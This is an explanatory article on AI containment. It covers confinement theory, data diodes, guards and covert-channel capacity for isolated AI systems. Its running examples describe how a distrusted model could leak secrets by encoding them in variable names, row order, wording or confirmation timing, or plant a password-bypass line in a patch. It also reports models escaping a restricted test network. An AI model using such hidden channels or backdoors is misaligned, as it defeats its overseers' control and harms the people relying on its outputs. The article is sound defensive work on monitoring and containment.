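# Releasing Outputs from Isolated AI Systems: Usefulness Against Containment

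## What is an isolated AI, and why do its outputs matter?

An isolated AI is an AI system that runs on computers with no connection to the outside except channels its operators control. Operators may isolate a system to test a new model before they trust it or to let it work on confidential records. They may also want to protect its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. But people outside can benefit from the model only if some of its results leave the machine, and any output that leaves can do harm. Operators therefore have to decide how much to let out, in what form and after what checks.

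Suppose a company keeps a capable model on a computer in a locked room, with no network cable or wireless hardware. An engineer upstairs has a program that crashes whenever two customers pay at the same moment. She copies its source code to a disk, carries it down and asks the model for a fix. The model writes forty changed lines, which can't fix the program upstairs until somebody carries them back up. The disk is an output channel, which is any path by which information from the isolated AI reaches people or machines outside. The screen in the locked room is also an output channel, because whoever reads it will remember some of it after leaving. Release is both the decision to let a particular output leave and the act of letting it leave.

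Security engineers call this arrangement an air gap. Robert Shirey's 2007 internet security glossary defines an *air gap* by two conditions. The systems have no physical connection, and data moves between them only by hand, under human control. NIST, a US government agency, defines a system's *logical perimeter* to include every intended user who receives its output without a reliable human review by an appropriate authority. By that standard, the engineer upstairs is inside the perimeter if patches reach her without that review, even if the system itself is in a locked room. A system with a filtered network connection is not isolated. OpenAI (2026) gave reason to think so in July, when it disclosed that models under test in an environment with restricted network access had reached outside services.

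### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory behind this is older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a program, the service, that someone else wrote and owns. The customer needs the result, but she also needs to be sure that the service won't pass her data to its owner. Lampson wanted a method that would prevent any confined program from leaking data. He accepted that a program that misbehaved might get stuck.

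Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use anything the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file in the owner's directory. Some systems also refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so the service can signal by holding a file open, which the owner detects when his own attempt to open it fails. Legitimate channels exist for a proper purpose. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner has to see and in which the service could encode private data through the amount. He estimated that restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, though eliminating it would take much more.

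Covert channels are paths that were never meant to carry information. For example, a service can vary its load on a machine while another program measures the changes in the machine's speed. Such a channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can send a message through it reliably as long as the effect isn't zero. The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria later defined a covert channel by policy instead of purpose, as one that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, noted that the same path can therefore be covert under one policy and authorized under another, so operators have to decide what they permit before they can count their covert channels.

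Lampson then gave four rules. He took for granted that a confined program keeps no memory from one call to the next.

- Total isolation: the program makes no calls on any other program. This is enough to stop leaks, and Lampson himself called it "quite impractical", since even reading a file means calling the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs everything else.
- Transitivity: if the program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the same confinement must cover that one too. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it.
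- Masking: the caller determines everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. For the bill this is less strange than it sounds. The customer computes the amount from published prices, and the service can turn the job down, much as a supplier can refuse a purchase order.
- Enforcement: the supervisor makes sure that what goes into the covert channels matches the caller's specification, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity.

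Enforcement can take a lot of resources. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can use fewer by bounding the capacity of the covert channels, which is the highest long-run rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. The weak point of the whole scheme is finding the channels. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list covered only those he had been able to think of.

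### From programs to AI

Writers on AI adopted this problem almost unchanged. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol meant to let people benefit from a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, while delaying the damage it might do. His proposals included a communication protocol designed to resist steganography (hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one), a ranking of communication levels by how much information they share, and the idea of "safe questions". The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) still lists Lampson's four rules as the minimum requirements for confining an AI.

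Lampson's case only partly fits an isolated AI. Masking works for the bill because the customer can calculate what the bill should be. The engineer can't calculate what the forty-line patch should be, or she would not have asked for it. An output is useful to her to the extent that she couldn't predict it, and the part she couldn't predict may contain things she doesn't want. In Lampson's setting, the answer also goes back to the person who supplied the private data, so there is little in it to keep from that person. The operators of an isolated AI have to guard against the answer itself, which replaces the bill as the main channel of concern.

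In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expected that prudent teams would test any human-level system heavily before using it, and that the system might be unsafe during testing. Their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as names for one idea and presents it as a tool for testing, without claiming that it would keep people safe in the long run. They also thought an air gap was not enough, because disconnecting the network does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from tampering. An AI might also get messages out by varying the computer's power use or hiding them in images it produces.

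Much of this argument is based on what a very capable system might do, and it was written before anyone had one to test. Their evidence on ordinary software was firmer. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's objection that a perfectly sealed AI system would be "impossible, or at least pointless". Operators who want to use the system have to let some information out, so in practice they are choosing which breaches of its isolation to accept.

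### Secrets out, harmful content in

An output can do harm in two ways, which call for different defenses. It can leak secrets, such as model weights, private data, or knowledge that is dangerous if misused. It can also contain harmful content, such as faulty code, manipulative text, or bad advice.

Lampson wrote that a service may leak information or fail to perform as advertised. He set the failures aside, partly because they leave the customer with wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. This reason is weaker for an AI, because a patch it writes may run correctly for a year and fail only on an input that nobody tried. An AI that planted the flaw deliberately would choose such an input.

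Computer security has long treated the two harms separately, as failures of confidentiality (or secrecy) and of integrity. Gligor's guide describes an accounts-payable program that prints names on signed checks. A hostile routine hidden in it takes instructions from a user who has no authority over payments, through a covert channel. Checks then go out for questionable reasons, although no secret has leaked.

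Recent work on AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through software tools, keeps the same division. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels each piece of data as secret or public, and as trusted or untrusted. The most restricted data is both secret and untrusted. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses two policies that earlier work on agents had built on such labels. The confidentiality policy lets data leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. The integrity policy allows an action only if the decision to take it is based entirely on trusted sources.

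These agents work on connected machines, and Kim and colleagues assume that the language model is trustworthy and that attackers reach it through the documents it reads. The operators of an isolated AI often can't assume the model is trustworthy. If they distrust it, they can't trust anything it writes, even with a record of where its inputs came from, so they have to examine the output.

The patch shows how one output can do either kind of harm. Suppose the forty lines fix the crash, but the model has chosen variable names that together spell out part of a customer's record. The patch would pass every software test and still leak the data. Now suppose the names are innocent, but one line lets a stranger log in without a password. A scan for customer data would find nothing. A single patch could contain both problems, and a team that ran only one of the two checks would approve the patch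 without finding both.

Formal definitions can have the same gap. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines a contained machine as one where neither the computation nor any output encodes or entails a leak of classified information. A machine could fully satisfy that definition and still output a broken patch.

### What operators can set, and what usefulness means

Operators have three settings to work with: how much leaves, in what form, and after what check.

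The output could be forty lines or a whole rewritten program, and operators can restrict its size with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave in a given time. This applies Lampson's advice to bound capacity to the legitimate channel as well as the covert ones. How much protection the limit gives depends on the secret. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm, because a sender capable of planning can use a tiny allowance to leak the most damaging fact available. For example, one bit can reveal whether a particular person has a particular diagnosis. The argument requires a receiver who already knows what the bit refers to, and it is weaker when the harm depends on leaking a great many bits, as in the theft of a large model's weights.

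The form of the output is a separate choice. The model could return readable source code, a compiled program that few people can inspect, or just the number of the faulty line. Some designs make the AI an oracle, a system restricted to answering questions, perhaps only with yes or no. A data diode is hardware that lets data move in only one direction, and a guard inspects, changes or blocks data passing between two networks.

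The check might be an automatic output filter, a run of the company's tests, a computer-verified proof, or a release review, in which authorized people examine the output before it leaves. The settings affect each other, since an hour is ample time to read forty lines of source code but far too little for forty thousand.

Each setting also costs something, and comparing them takes a measure of what isolation gives up. Usefulness here means the value of the outputs that reach users, less the losses from delay and the cost of the channel and its checks:

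usefulness = value of released outputs − loss from delay − cost of release

Suppose the engineer's fix is worth $10,000 on the day she asks, and $1,000 less for each day the crashes continue. A review that takes two days and $1,500 of staff time leaves $6,500. If the reviewers wrongly reject the fix, the company loses the $1,500. If they reject one good fix in five, the average value is $4,900, less than half of what the same model would deliver with no review. The formula deliberately leaves out the harm that bad outputs cause, so that operators can see what each reduction in harm costs them.

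Kim and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of the tradeoff in practice, though they tested connected agents. They compared their label-tracking system with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. On 17 office-style tasks, their system cut approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 and completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On a set of command-line tasks, requests fell by a factor of 22.5 and completion by 9.7 percentage points. Whether this makes the system more useful depends on how disruptive interruptions are and how much the unfinished tasks matter, which will differ between workplaces.

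Containment settings also affect how researchers behave. Babcock and colleagues expected researchers in a competitive race to refuse the strictest measures, such as limiting an AI to a few yes-or-no answers, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind. They also worried that a researcher who reached the limits of a container's usability might get frustrated and break something critical to security to get around it. In the locked room, an engineer whose program keeps crashing and who faces a two-day wait for review might use a spare cable to connect the AI's computer to the network.

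## What does a one-way transfer guard stop?

A spare cable between the AI's computer and the office network would carry traffic in both directions, and nobody would have a record of it. To avoid the same problem, military and intelligence networks combine a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, with a guard that checks what goes through. Together they stop commands from coming back along the line and block files that break an agreed format or contain hidden programs. They don't stop a correctly formatted file whose contents are false or dangerous, and an untrustworthy AI can write such a file as easily as a good file.

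### The diode and the guard

Most data diodes work with light. An ordinary fiber-optic link has a path for each direction, with a transmitter and a light detector at each end. A diode keeps only one path. The sending side has a laser or LED but no working detector, and the receiving side has a detector but no light source, so the device cannot send a signal back. Ordinary network cards often do not transmit until they detect light from the other end, so builders of simple diodes supply that light from a spare transmitter on the sending side. A firewall can also block return traffic, but an attacker who takes it over can change its rules, whereas reversing a diode requires rebuilding the hardware.

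Most network software can't use such a link directly. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, starts with an exchange of messages and requires confirmation of the data it sends. Engineers therefore put a computer on each side of the diode. The computer on the sending side replies to the sender as if it were the destination, then sends the contents across with a protocol that needs no replies, such as UDP. The one on the receiving side opens a new connection to the real destination. This arrangement, called a protocol break, also improves security because the original network packets never reach the other side and so can't be used to attack anything there.

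The guard inspects the data, since the diode doesn't. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, describes a guard as a network proxy that also filters data, typically outgoing data. A cross-domain solution is the larger system around the guard, with several filters, identity checks, logs and usually one or more diodes. The agency warns that a guard on its own may lack some of these parts, and that a diode with no other checks is not enough.

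It also points out that carrying a disk between two systems bridges the air gap for as long as the transfer takes. The engineer's disk in the locked room therefore needs the same checks as a cable would.

### One report on its way out

Suppose the engineer now wants to know which payments failed last month and why. The isolated AI writes a word-processor document with two pages of text, a forty-row table and a chart. The steps below follow the Australian advice, but the details are invented.

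1. Request: an operator on the AI's side submits the document and names the recipient. The guard blocks everything by default, so it first checks who the operator is and whether that person may send this type of file to this destination.
2. Conversion: a program copies the table into a plain text file with four fields in each row, which are the date, an error code, the number of failures and a short comment. It discards the rest, including the chart and the two pages of text.
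3. Check of structure: a separate program compares the file with a schema, a precise description of what a valid file looks like. The date must fall in last month, the error code must be on the company's list, the number must be a whole number below 100,000, and the comment can have at most 80 letters, digits and spaces. One bad row blocks the whole file.
4. Check of content: the guard searches for things that must not leave, such as card numbers. It also reads the file's sensitivity label and confirms that the destination may hold such material. A classifier may judge the meaning of the comments at this point, or a person may have to approve the file.
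5. One-way transfer: the near-side computer splits the file into numbered packets, adds a checksum (a short value calculated from the contents) and sends everything across the diode.
6. Rebuilding: the far-side computer puts the packets in order and recalculates the checksum to detect damage. It then repeats the check of structure, since an attacker may have taken over the programs on the AI's side. Finally it makes a new document from the company's own template, and it can draw a new chart from the numbers.
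7. Log: both sides record who made the request, what each check decided and what left. The AI must have no way to edit these records.

The converter is the component most at risk, because it has to open a complicated file that may be malicious. If the file exploits a bug and takes over the converter, the attacker still has to get something past the structure check, which never opens the original file. The converter and the checker should therefore be separate programs, preferably on separate machines.

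The checker can also be very small. The security vendor Glasswall converts files in software and verifies the results in FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a manufacturer can configure for one task. Glasswall traces this "transform and verify" approach to a design pattern from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Hardware configured this way is harder to subvert than a general-purpose computer, but it can only enforce the rules its designers gave it.

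The Australian Signals Directorate advises that a guard should normally block all data when a component fails. This protects the secrets, but the engineer has to wait until somebody repairs the guard. The Directorate also advises that filters for complex files should reset between sessions so that one hostile file can't affect the next.

### What simple formats lose

A modern word-processor document is a compressed archive of smaller files. It can hold styles, pictures, author names, deleted text and a complete spreadsheet with programs inside it. A guard that accepts such a document needs software to read every format it might contain, and a bug in any of that software could let an attacker in. The document can also hold things a reviewer never sees, such as white text on a white page or the cropped part of a photograph, which a row with four fields has no place for. The Australian agency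 says that, as a general rule, confidence in the checks falls as the data gets more complex, and it advises operators to limit the file types they accept.

A less drastic method is content disarm and reconstruction. A program takes a file apart, removes whatever doesn't conform to the format's specification and builds a clean copy of the same type. It extracts embedded files and treats each one separately. This keeps most of the formatting and pictures, but the result is still a complex document that is hard to verify.

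Pictures can go through a similar process. A program decodes the image into pixels, changes their values slightly, and saves it again. The picture looks the same to a person, but any code hidden in the original file is gone. The small changes to the pixels can also destroy a hidden message, though a sender who expects the conversion can hide the message in a way that survives it.

How much an output loses in conversion depends on what it is. The engineer's report lost its chart, layout and explanation. A spreadsheet reduced to plain values loses its formulas, so the reader can see a total but can't see how the AI calculated it. A drawing of a machine part might lose everything useful. Source code is already plain text, so the forty-line patch could pass through a converter almost unchanged.

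A converter could also deliberately alter the patch by standardizing the spacing, deleting the comments and renaming every new variable v1, v2 and so on. If the model had spelled out a customer's record in the variable names, the renaming would erase it. The patch would work the same way but be harder to read, so the engineer would be less likely to notice a line that let strangers log in without a password.

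That line would survive any conversion of this kind, because the converter has to preserve what the program does. The Australian agency describes the aim as keeping the business information while changing the underlying data. This works well against malicious code in a file whose visible contents are harmless, but does nothing when the information itself is harmful.

Secrets can get through even a simple format. In the payment report, the AI could encode a message in the order of the rows. Sorting the rows by date and error code would prevent this, but the AI could still send a message through its choice of words in the comments or by falsifying the last digit of each count. The agency accepts that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data. A guard handling complex files can therefore reduce how much hidden data gets through but is unlikely to block it all, and a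 search for forbidden words won't stop a sender that is deliberately hiding information.

### Which direction needs the check?

The classic rules about which way data may flow come from two models developed at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organization. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out theirs in 1973 to protect military secrets. A program may read data only at its own level of secrecy or below, and may write only at its own level or above. A program that can read secret files therefore can't copy them into an unclassified file, even if someone has hidden a hostile routine in the program. Kenneth Biba's model, published in 1977, reverses these rules to protect integrity. In its strict form, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy.

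In a classified network, the more secret side is usually also the more trusted. Each direction of travel therefore breaks one of the rules, and the guard can use different checks for each. It needs to check incoming files for malicious content and outgoing files for secrets.

An isolated AI doesn't fit this arrangement. It may hold secrets that nobody outside should see, while its outputs deserve less trust than the office systems that receive them. Both rules then apply to the same path:

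| Movement of data | Secrecy rule (Bell and LaPadula) | Integrity rule (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to classified network | allows | forbids |
| Classified network to outside | forbids | allows |
| Trusted office to isolated AI | allows | allows |
| Isolated AI to trusted office | forbids | forbids |

The two models, applied strictly, forbid every release from an isolated AI, so a person or program with the authority to make exceptions has to approve each one. The guard also has to run an export check for secrets when the output leaves, and an import check that treats it like a file from a stranger when it arrives. For the patch, the import check could involve running it first on a test machine with no access to real payments. A company that copied only the export check from a military system would search the patch for customer data, then install it on the live payment server without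 testing it.

A military guard can also confirm that a message came from an approved system and that nobody altered it on the way. For an isolated AI, that check would only confirm that the output came from the system its operators distrust.

The table is also based on the assumption that the office's files are trustworthy, and some of them won't be. For example, the engineer could pass the AI a customer complaint in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to put account details in its next report. The Australian agency lists this kind of round trip, where an attacker sends something in to get secrets out, among the main threats to protected networks. Sanitizing the complaint would not solve the problem if the instruction is ordinary text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) adds a control that recommends treating external content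 retrieved by AI agents as untrusted even after sanitization.

A diode protects different things depending on which way it faces. If it points inward, the AI can receive files but can't answer, which protects its secrets but makes it useless to anyone outside. If it points outward, the AI can send files out, but nobody can use that line to send it a command or a file. An outward diode suits a factory that sends temperature readings to an office, since the readings are rarely secret and the main danger is someone taking control of the machinery. Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways, describes using such hardware as established advice for industrial networks in *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*. An outward diode offers no protection against what the forty lines of the AI's patch contain.

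The engineer's questions also have to get in, so a working system needs an inward path. With one diode for each direction, the paths form a loop, and an attacker could slowly exchange messages through it. Separating the paths still helps. *Diodes* (2025), from New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency, the GCSB, explains that one-way paths make it much harder to use the same route both to launch an attack and to carry information out. Each path can also have its own checks.

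If the guard is on the far side of an outward diode, its verdicts also can't travel back to the AI along the same line. This matters more for an AI than for a factory, because a model that could see which drafts got through might learn what the guard misses. The Australian agency advises that guards give no security-related feedback when a transfer fails, mainly to keep information from the less trusted network. The same precaution is sensible on the AI's side, but it has a drawback. An engineer whose patch fails the check will want to tell the AI what was wrong, and every explanation she sends back reveals something about how the guard works.

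### How does the sender know the data arrived?

Without a reply, the near-side computer can't confirm that its packets reached the other side. Engineers compensate by sending extra copies or adding data from which the receiver can reconstruct missing packets. Suppose the diode link loses one packet in 10,000 and a report takes 1,000 packets. The chance of losing at least one is about 9.5%. If the sender transmits every packet twice, a packet is missing only when both copies are lost, and the chance falls to about one in 100,000. Real losses often come in bursts, so the improvement would probably be smaller, and the sender still couldn't detect a failed transfer.

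The sender also gets no signal when the receiver is falling behind. Operators have to set a speed the receiver can handle even at its slowest, or accept that some data will be lost when the receiver's memory fills up. Numbering the files makes gaps detectable on the receiving side, but someone then has to arrange for the missing file to be sent again, perhaps by walking to the locked room.

Letting the receiver reply solves these problems but creates a return channel. Even if the only permitted reply is "received", the receiver can send data by varying the delay. For example, a reply after 10 milliseconds could mean 0, and one after 50 milliseconds could mean 1. The guard would then contain one of Lampson's covert channels.

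The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a compromise called the pump, which Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz described in 1993. They considered a less secret system, Low, that sends messages to a more secret one, High. Low needs confirmation that its messages arrived safely, but a hostile program in High could leak secrets through the timing of those confirmations.

The pump sits between the two systems. When Low sends a message, the pump stores it in a buffer and later passes it to High. It tracks the average time High took to confirm the most recent messages. The pump sends Low its own confirmation of every message rather than forwarding High's, and it delays each one by a random time whose average matches High's.

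Suppose the pump averages High's last four confirmation times, which were 20, 30, 25 and 45 milliseconds, so its own delays average 30 milliseconds. A hostile program in High now waits 110 milliseconds before confirming a message, as a signal. If the pump relayed the confirmation directly, Low would detect the difference at once. Instead, the 110 replaces the 20 in the pump's average, which rises to 52.5. If the random delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones increasingly rare, the chance that a given delay exceeds 40 milliseconds rises from about 26% to about 47%. Low can therefore learn very little from a single slow confirmation. It would have to observe many to read the signal, which makes the channel slower.

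The moving average slows Low to roughly High's pace, so the buffer seldom fills. If the delays were unrelated to High's speed and High were slow, Low would keep sending until the buffer was full. The pump would then have to wait for High to make space before it could accept anything else, and High could control Low's waiting time directly. The pump preserves reliable delivery and most of the speed of an ordinary connection, but it leaves a small covert channel, whose capacity its designers can estimate and reduce.

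This design fits the path by which tasks enter an isolated AI. There the AI is in High's position and could leak information through the timing of its confirmations. On the outward path, the AI sends and the office confirms, so the timing of the office's confirmations could carry a message into the AI. A pump facing the other way would limit that channel. Operators would need to put it before the content check, so that a confirmation shows only that the file reached the buffer, not whether the guard approved it.

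The pump passes the messages themselves without examining them. That was reasonable for the laboratory, because Low's messages held no secrets that High was not allowed to see. With an isolated AI, the outgoing messages are the main danger, and a pump does not stop harmful ones.

### What governments require now

The UK changed its approach to cross-domain security in May 2026. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes it as a way of managing risks in data flows, and "not just a single appliance" between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the agency now treats it as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves.

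The guidance has six design principles, which replace the older ones for new systems, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Each of the thirteen older principles described a protection that a product should offer against one kind of attack. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* lists protection against network attacks, harmful content and unauthorized export among them. The new principles focus on the whole route that data takes rather than the product. The older principles will stay in the NCSC's assurance program for the medium term.

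The NCSC is also retiring its earlier design patterns for importing and exporting data, and new ones will replace them over time. "Transform and verify" comes from the import pattern. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* lists that pattern's main steps as converting complex files into simple ones, verifying their structure and meaning, and preventing active code from running at the destination. The sequence still makes sense as part of a pipeline, and Australia continues to recommend conversion followed by validation.

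The NCSC wrote its guidance for organizations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find or buy unknown software flaws and combine several of them. Digital Watch reports that the agency also considered the use of AI to find such flaws. If the AI system behind the guard can find them itself, its operators should plan for an inside attacker with the same skills.

Australia's rules are more specific. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) calls for a cross-domain solution between any secret or top secret network and a network in a different security domain. The inward and outward paths must be isolated from each other and have independent checks, with a protocol break at each network layer. Operators should log security events centrally. At least every three months, they should also check a sample of transfer events against the system's policies to find failures. Diodes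 on these networks need a high-assurance evaluation, the most demanding kind.

The GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025) forbids New Zealand agencies from building a gateway that lets data flow directly from a top secret network to any network below secret, or from a secret or confidential network to an unclassified one. A highly classified system that needs an internet connection must connect through an intermediate network with a lower classification. Two-way gateways on these networks need a diode and separate equipment for each direction, and they generally carry only highly structured messages. Designated people must authorize every export, and the agency must log it.

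A company with an isolated AI could copy the intermediate step. The patch would go from the locked room to a test network, where engineers could run it on made-up payments before moving it to the live server. An error in the first guard would then be less likely to do immediate damage. The restriction to structured messages would be harder to copy, because much of what people want from an AI is free text or code.

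The Australian agency also expects these systems to cost much more to run than others of similar size, and it suggests using an existing cross-domain solution, or changing working practices, before building a new one. The Australian and New Zealand agencies give reasons for their rules but no figures for how often guards miss something, so a company can't use the rules to calculate how much harm it would prevent.

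The GCSB recommends monitoring the volume of data passing through a diode, because a sudden change may be a sign of an attack. The Australian agency wants guards to act when traffic exceeds a set threshold. Neither agency gives a number for that threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm a breach of the network would cause.

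## How much information can leave before a limit stops protecting?

A limit on how fast data leaves a system protects a secret only if the secret is too big to get out in the time available. At 1 bit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years to leave, but a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes, and the answer to a yes-or-no question would take one second. Operators therefore have to base the limit on the smallest secret they want to protect. For small secrets, a limit strict enough to help would often also block the useful outputs.

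### Measuring a leak

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer that the receiver expected carries less. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability P as −log₂ P bits, so a one-in-two event carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3. The entropy of a message X is the average surprise over all the values it could take:

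H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

The receiver may get Y, a damaged version of the message X. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the receiver's average remaining uncertainty about X after seeing Y. Mutual information, H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much the receiver learned about X. Suppose a hostile program sends 0s and 1s equally often and each arrives correctly 75% of the time. The receiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each symbol and ends with about 0.81, so each symbol delivers about 0.19 bits.

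Capacity is the most mutual information a sender can achieve by changing how often it uses each symbol. Some symbols take longer to send than others, so Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, divide by the mean time per symbol, E(T):

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / E(T)

A hostile receiver can signal 0 by confirming a message after 10 milliseconds and 1 by confirming it after 50. If it uses both equally often, it sends 1 bit every 30 milliseconds on average, or 33 bits per second. If it uses the faster one for 75% of its signals, each signal carries only 0.81 bits on average, but the mean time falls to 20 milliseconds and the rate rises to about 41 bits per second. This is almost exactly the channel's capacity, the maximum rate it can reach.

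A covert channel's capacity also depends on other activity on the machine. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) analyzes a system with a single switch that every user can flip and read. If only the hostile program flips it, the spy learns 1 bit per reading. If other users are equally likely to flip it an odd or an even number of times between readings, the spy learns nothing from its position and the capacity is zero. An engineer who assumed a busy machine could therefore report zero capacity for a channel that carries a full bit per reading when nobody else is active. An isolated AI may share its machine with very few other users, so operators should assume that no such noise will reduce the capacity.

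### The Orange Book thresholds

In 1985, the US Defense Department published numerical thresholds for covert channels in its computer security evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classed a channel above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. The Department thought a system should not be called secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device displayed it.

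The US Department of Defense considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Some slow channels are built so deeply into a system that removing them would be very expensive, and slowing a channel down often slows legitimate users too. For channels that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, the Department wanted systems to be able to record their use wherever possible. Recording does not hurt performance, and it lets administrators detect a serious leak and respond.

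These thresholds come from the speed of 1980s terminals and the cost of repairs. None of them depends on the size of the secret, which makes a large difference:

| What leaves | 0.1 bits per second | 1 bit per second | 100 bits per second | 1 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer (1 bit) | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.01 seconds | 1 microsecond |
| Encryption key (128 bits) | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 0.13 milliseconds |
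| Forty-line patch (12,800 bits) | 36 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 minutes | 13 milliseconds |
| Model weights (1 terabyte) | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 93 days |

The patch has forty characters per line and 8 bits per character, uncompressed. It is a hundred times the size of the key, so any limit that lets the engineer have her patch on the same day would let the key out within minutes. The weights are more than 600 million times the size of the patch. A limit on quantity can protect secrets much larger than the outputs people need, but not smaller ones.

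Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, objected to tolerating slow leaks, arguing that slowing a channel or adding noise usually delays a leak without preventing it. In one of their examples, a channel sends one bit about every 17 minutes, and each bit has a 25% chance of being wrong. A spy who wants one yes-or-no answer can have the leaking program repeat it and believe whichever answer arrives more often. After about five hours, the spy can be 99% confident in the result.

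They accepted slow channels in a few cases. Some military information is secret only briefly, and a leak that takes a day does no harm if the secret expires in an hour. A company that can price its data may also find that a slow leak costs less than a system without one. For most other systems, they wanted designers to eliminate covert channels altogether, mainly by giving each level of secrecy its own processors. An isolated AI already has its own computer, but separating processors can't remove the channel that carries its answers to the engineer, who still needs them.

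### Why zero capacity can still be unsafe

Capacity is a long-run average rate, so a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message. Moskowitz and Kang described a noiseless channel that carries one bit per use. The first bit takes 1 tick (a unit of time), and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. As n grows, the average rate n / (2ⁿ − 1) falls toward zero, so the capacity is zero. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 ticks.

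If a tick is one second, ten bits take 17 minutes to send and twenty take 12 days. A 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. The channel's slowness protects the key well but gives almost no protection to a yes-or-no answer.

Their second example carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterward, so it also has zero capacity. It resembles a plausible way to use an isolated AI, in which operators run a model once, take out a single report and delete the model. The rate averaged over unlimited time is zero, even though everything in the report has left.

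They therefore proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It covers the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to leave, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. For example, a company might forbid any hidden 10-bit message from leaving within a week with more than 60% of its bits correct, when guessing would get 50%. The doubling channel fails that test in 17 minutes. Moskowitz and Kang did not recommend particular values, since the right ones depend on the secret, but they suggested tightening the criterion for more sensitive material.

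### What noise costs legitimate users

Under their formula, designers can reduce capacity by making symbols take longer, which raises E(T), or by adding noise, which raises H(X|Y). Moskowitz and Kang calculated the penalty of adding noise for a database that keeps copies of its records at several levels of secrecy. When a low-level user called Low wants to update a record, every higher user votes to commit or abort the change, and a single abort vote cancels it. A trusted program collects the votes and reports only the result to Low.

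A hostile high-level user, High, can send a 1 to a low-level user, Low, by voting to abort, and Low always receives it correctly. To send a 0, High votes to commit, but Low sees a successful update only if all the other users commit too. With 13 other users who each abort 10% of the time, that happens with probability 0.9¹³, or about 25%. The rest of the time, Low reads the 0 as a 1. This noise cuts the capacity from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15.

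It also slows honest work. When nobody is hostile, all 15 users, including Low and High, have to commit, and each has a 10% chance of aborting. The mean wait is 1 / 0.9¹⁵, or about 4.9 attempts per update, where it would be 1 with no aborts. The same calculation for other abort rates gives:

| Chance that each user aborts | Capacity (bits per attempt) | Mean attempts per honest update | Bits a spy could send in that time |
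|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 | 0.84 |

The last column shows that the leak per completed update hardly falls, because the noise slows honest users by nearly the same factor as the spy. A company that rejected outputs from its isolated AI at random would have a similar problem, because the engineer would have to repeat requests as often as a hidden message had to restart. The pump, which delays confirmations at random, avoids most of this slowdown for honest users, but it only limits leaks through timing.

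### Unintended information in useful answers

An answer can hide a message in any free choice, not only in variable names. Suppose the patch has ten places where the model can choose between two equally good options, such as the order of two independent lines. Those choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the same fix. A model free to pick any of them can send 10 bits to someone who knows the encoding, so 13 such patches could carry a 128-bit key.

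The entropy of an answer has two parts, the information in its content and the information in how the model expresses that content:

H(answer) = H(content) + H(wording | content)

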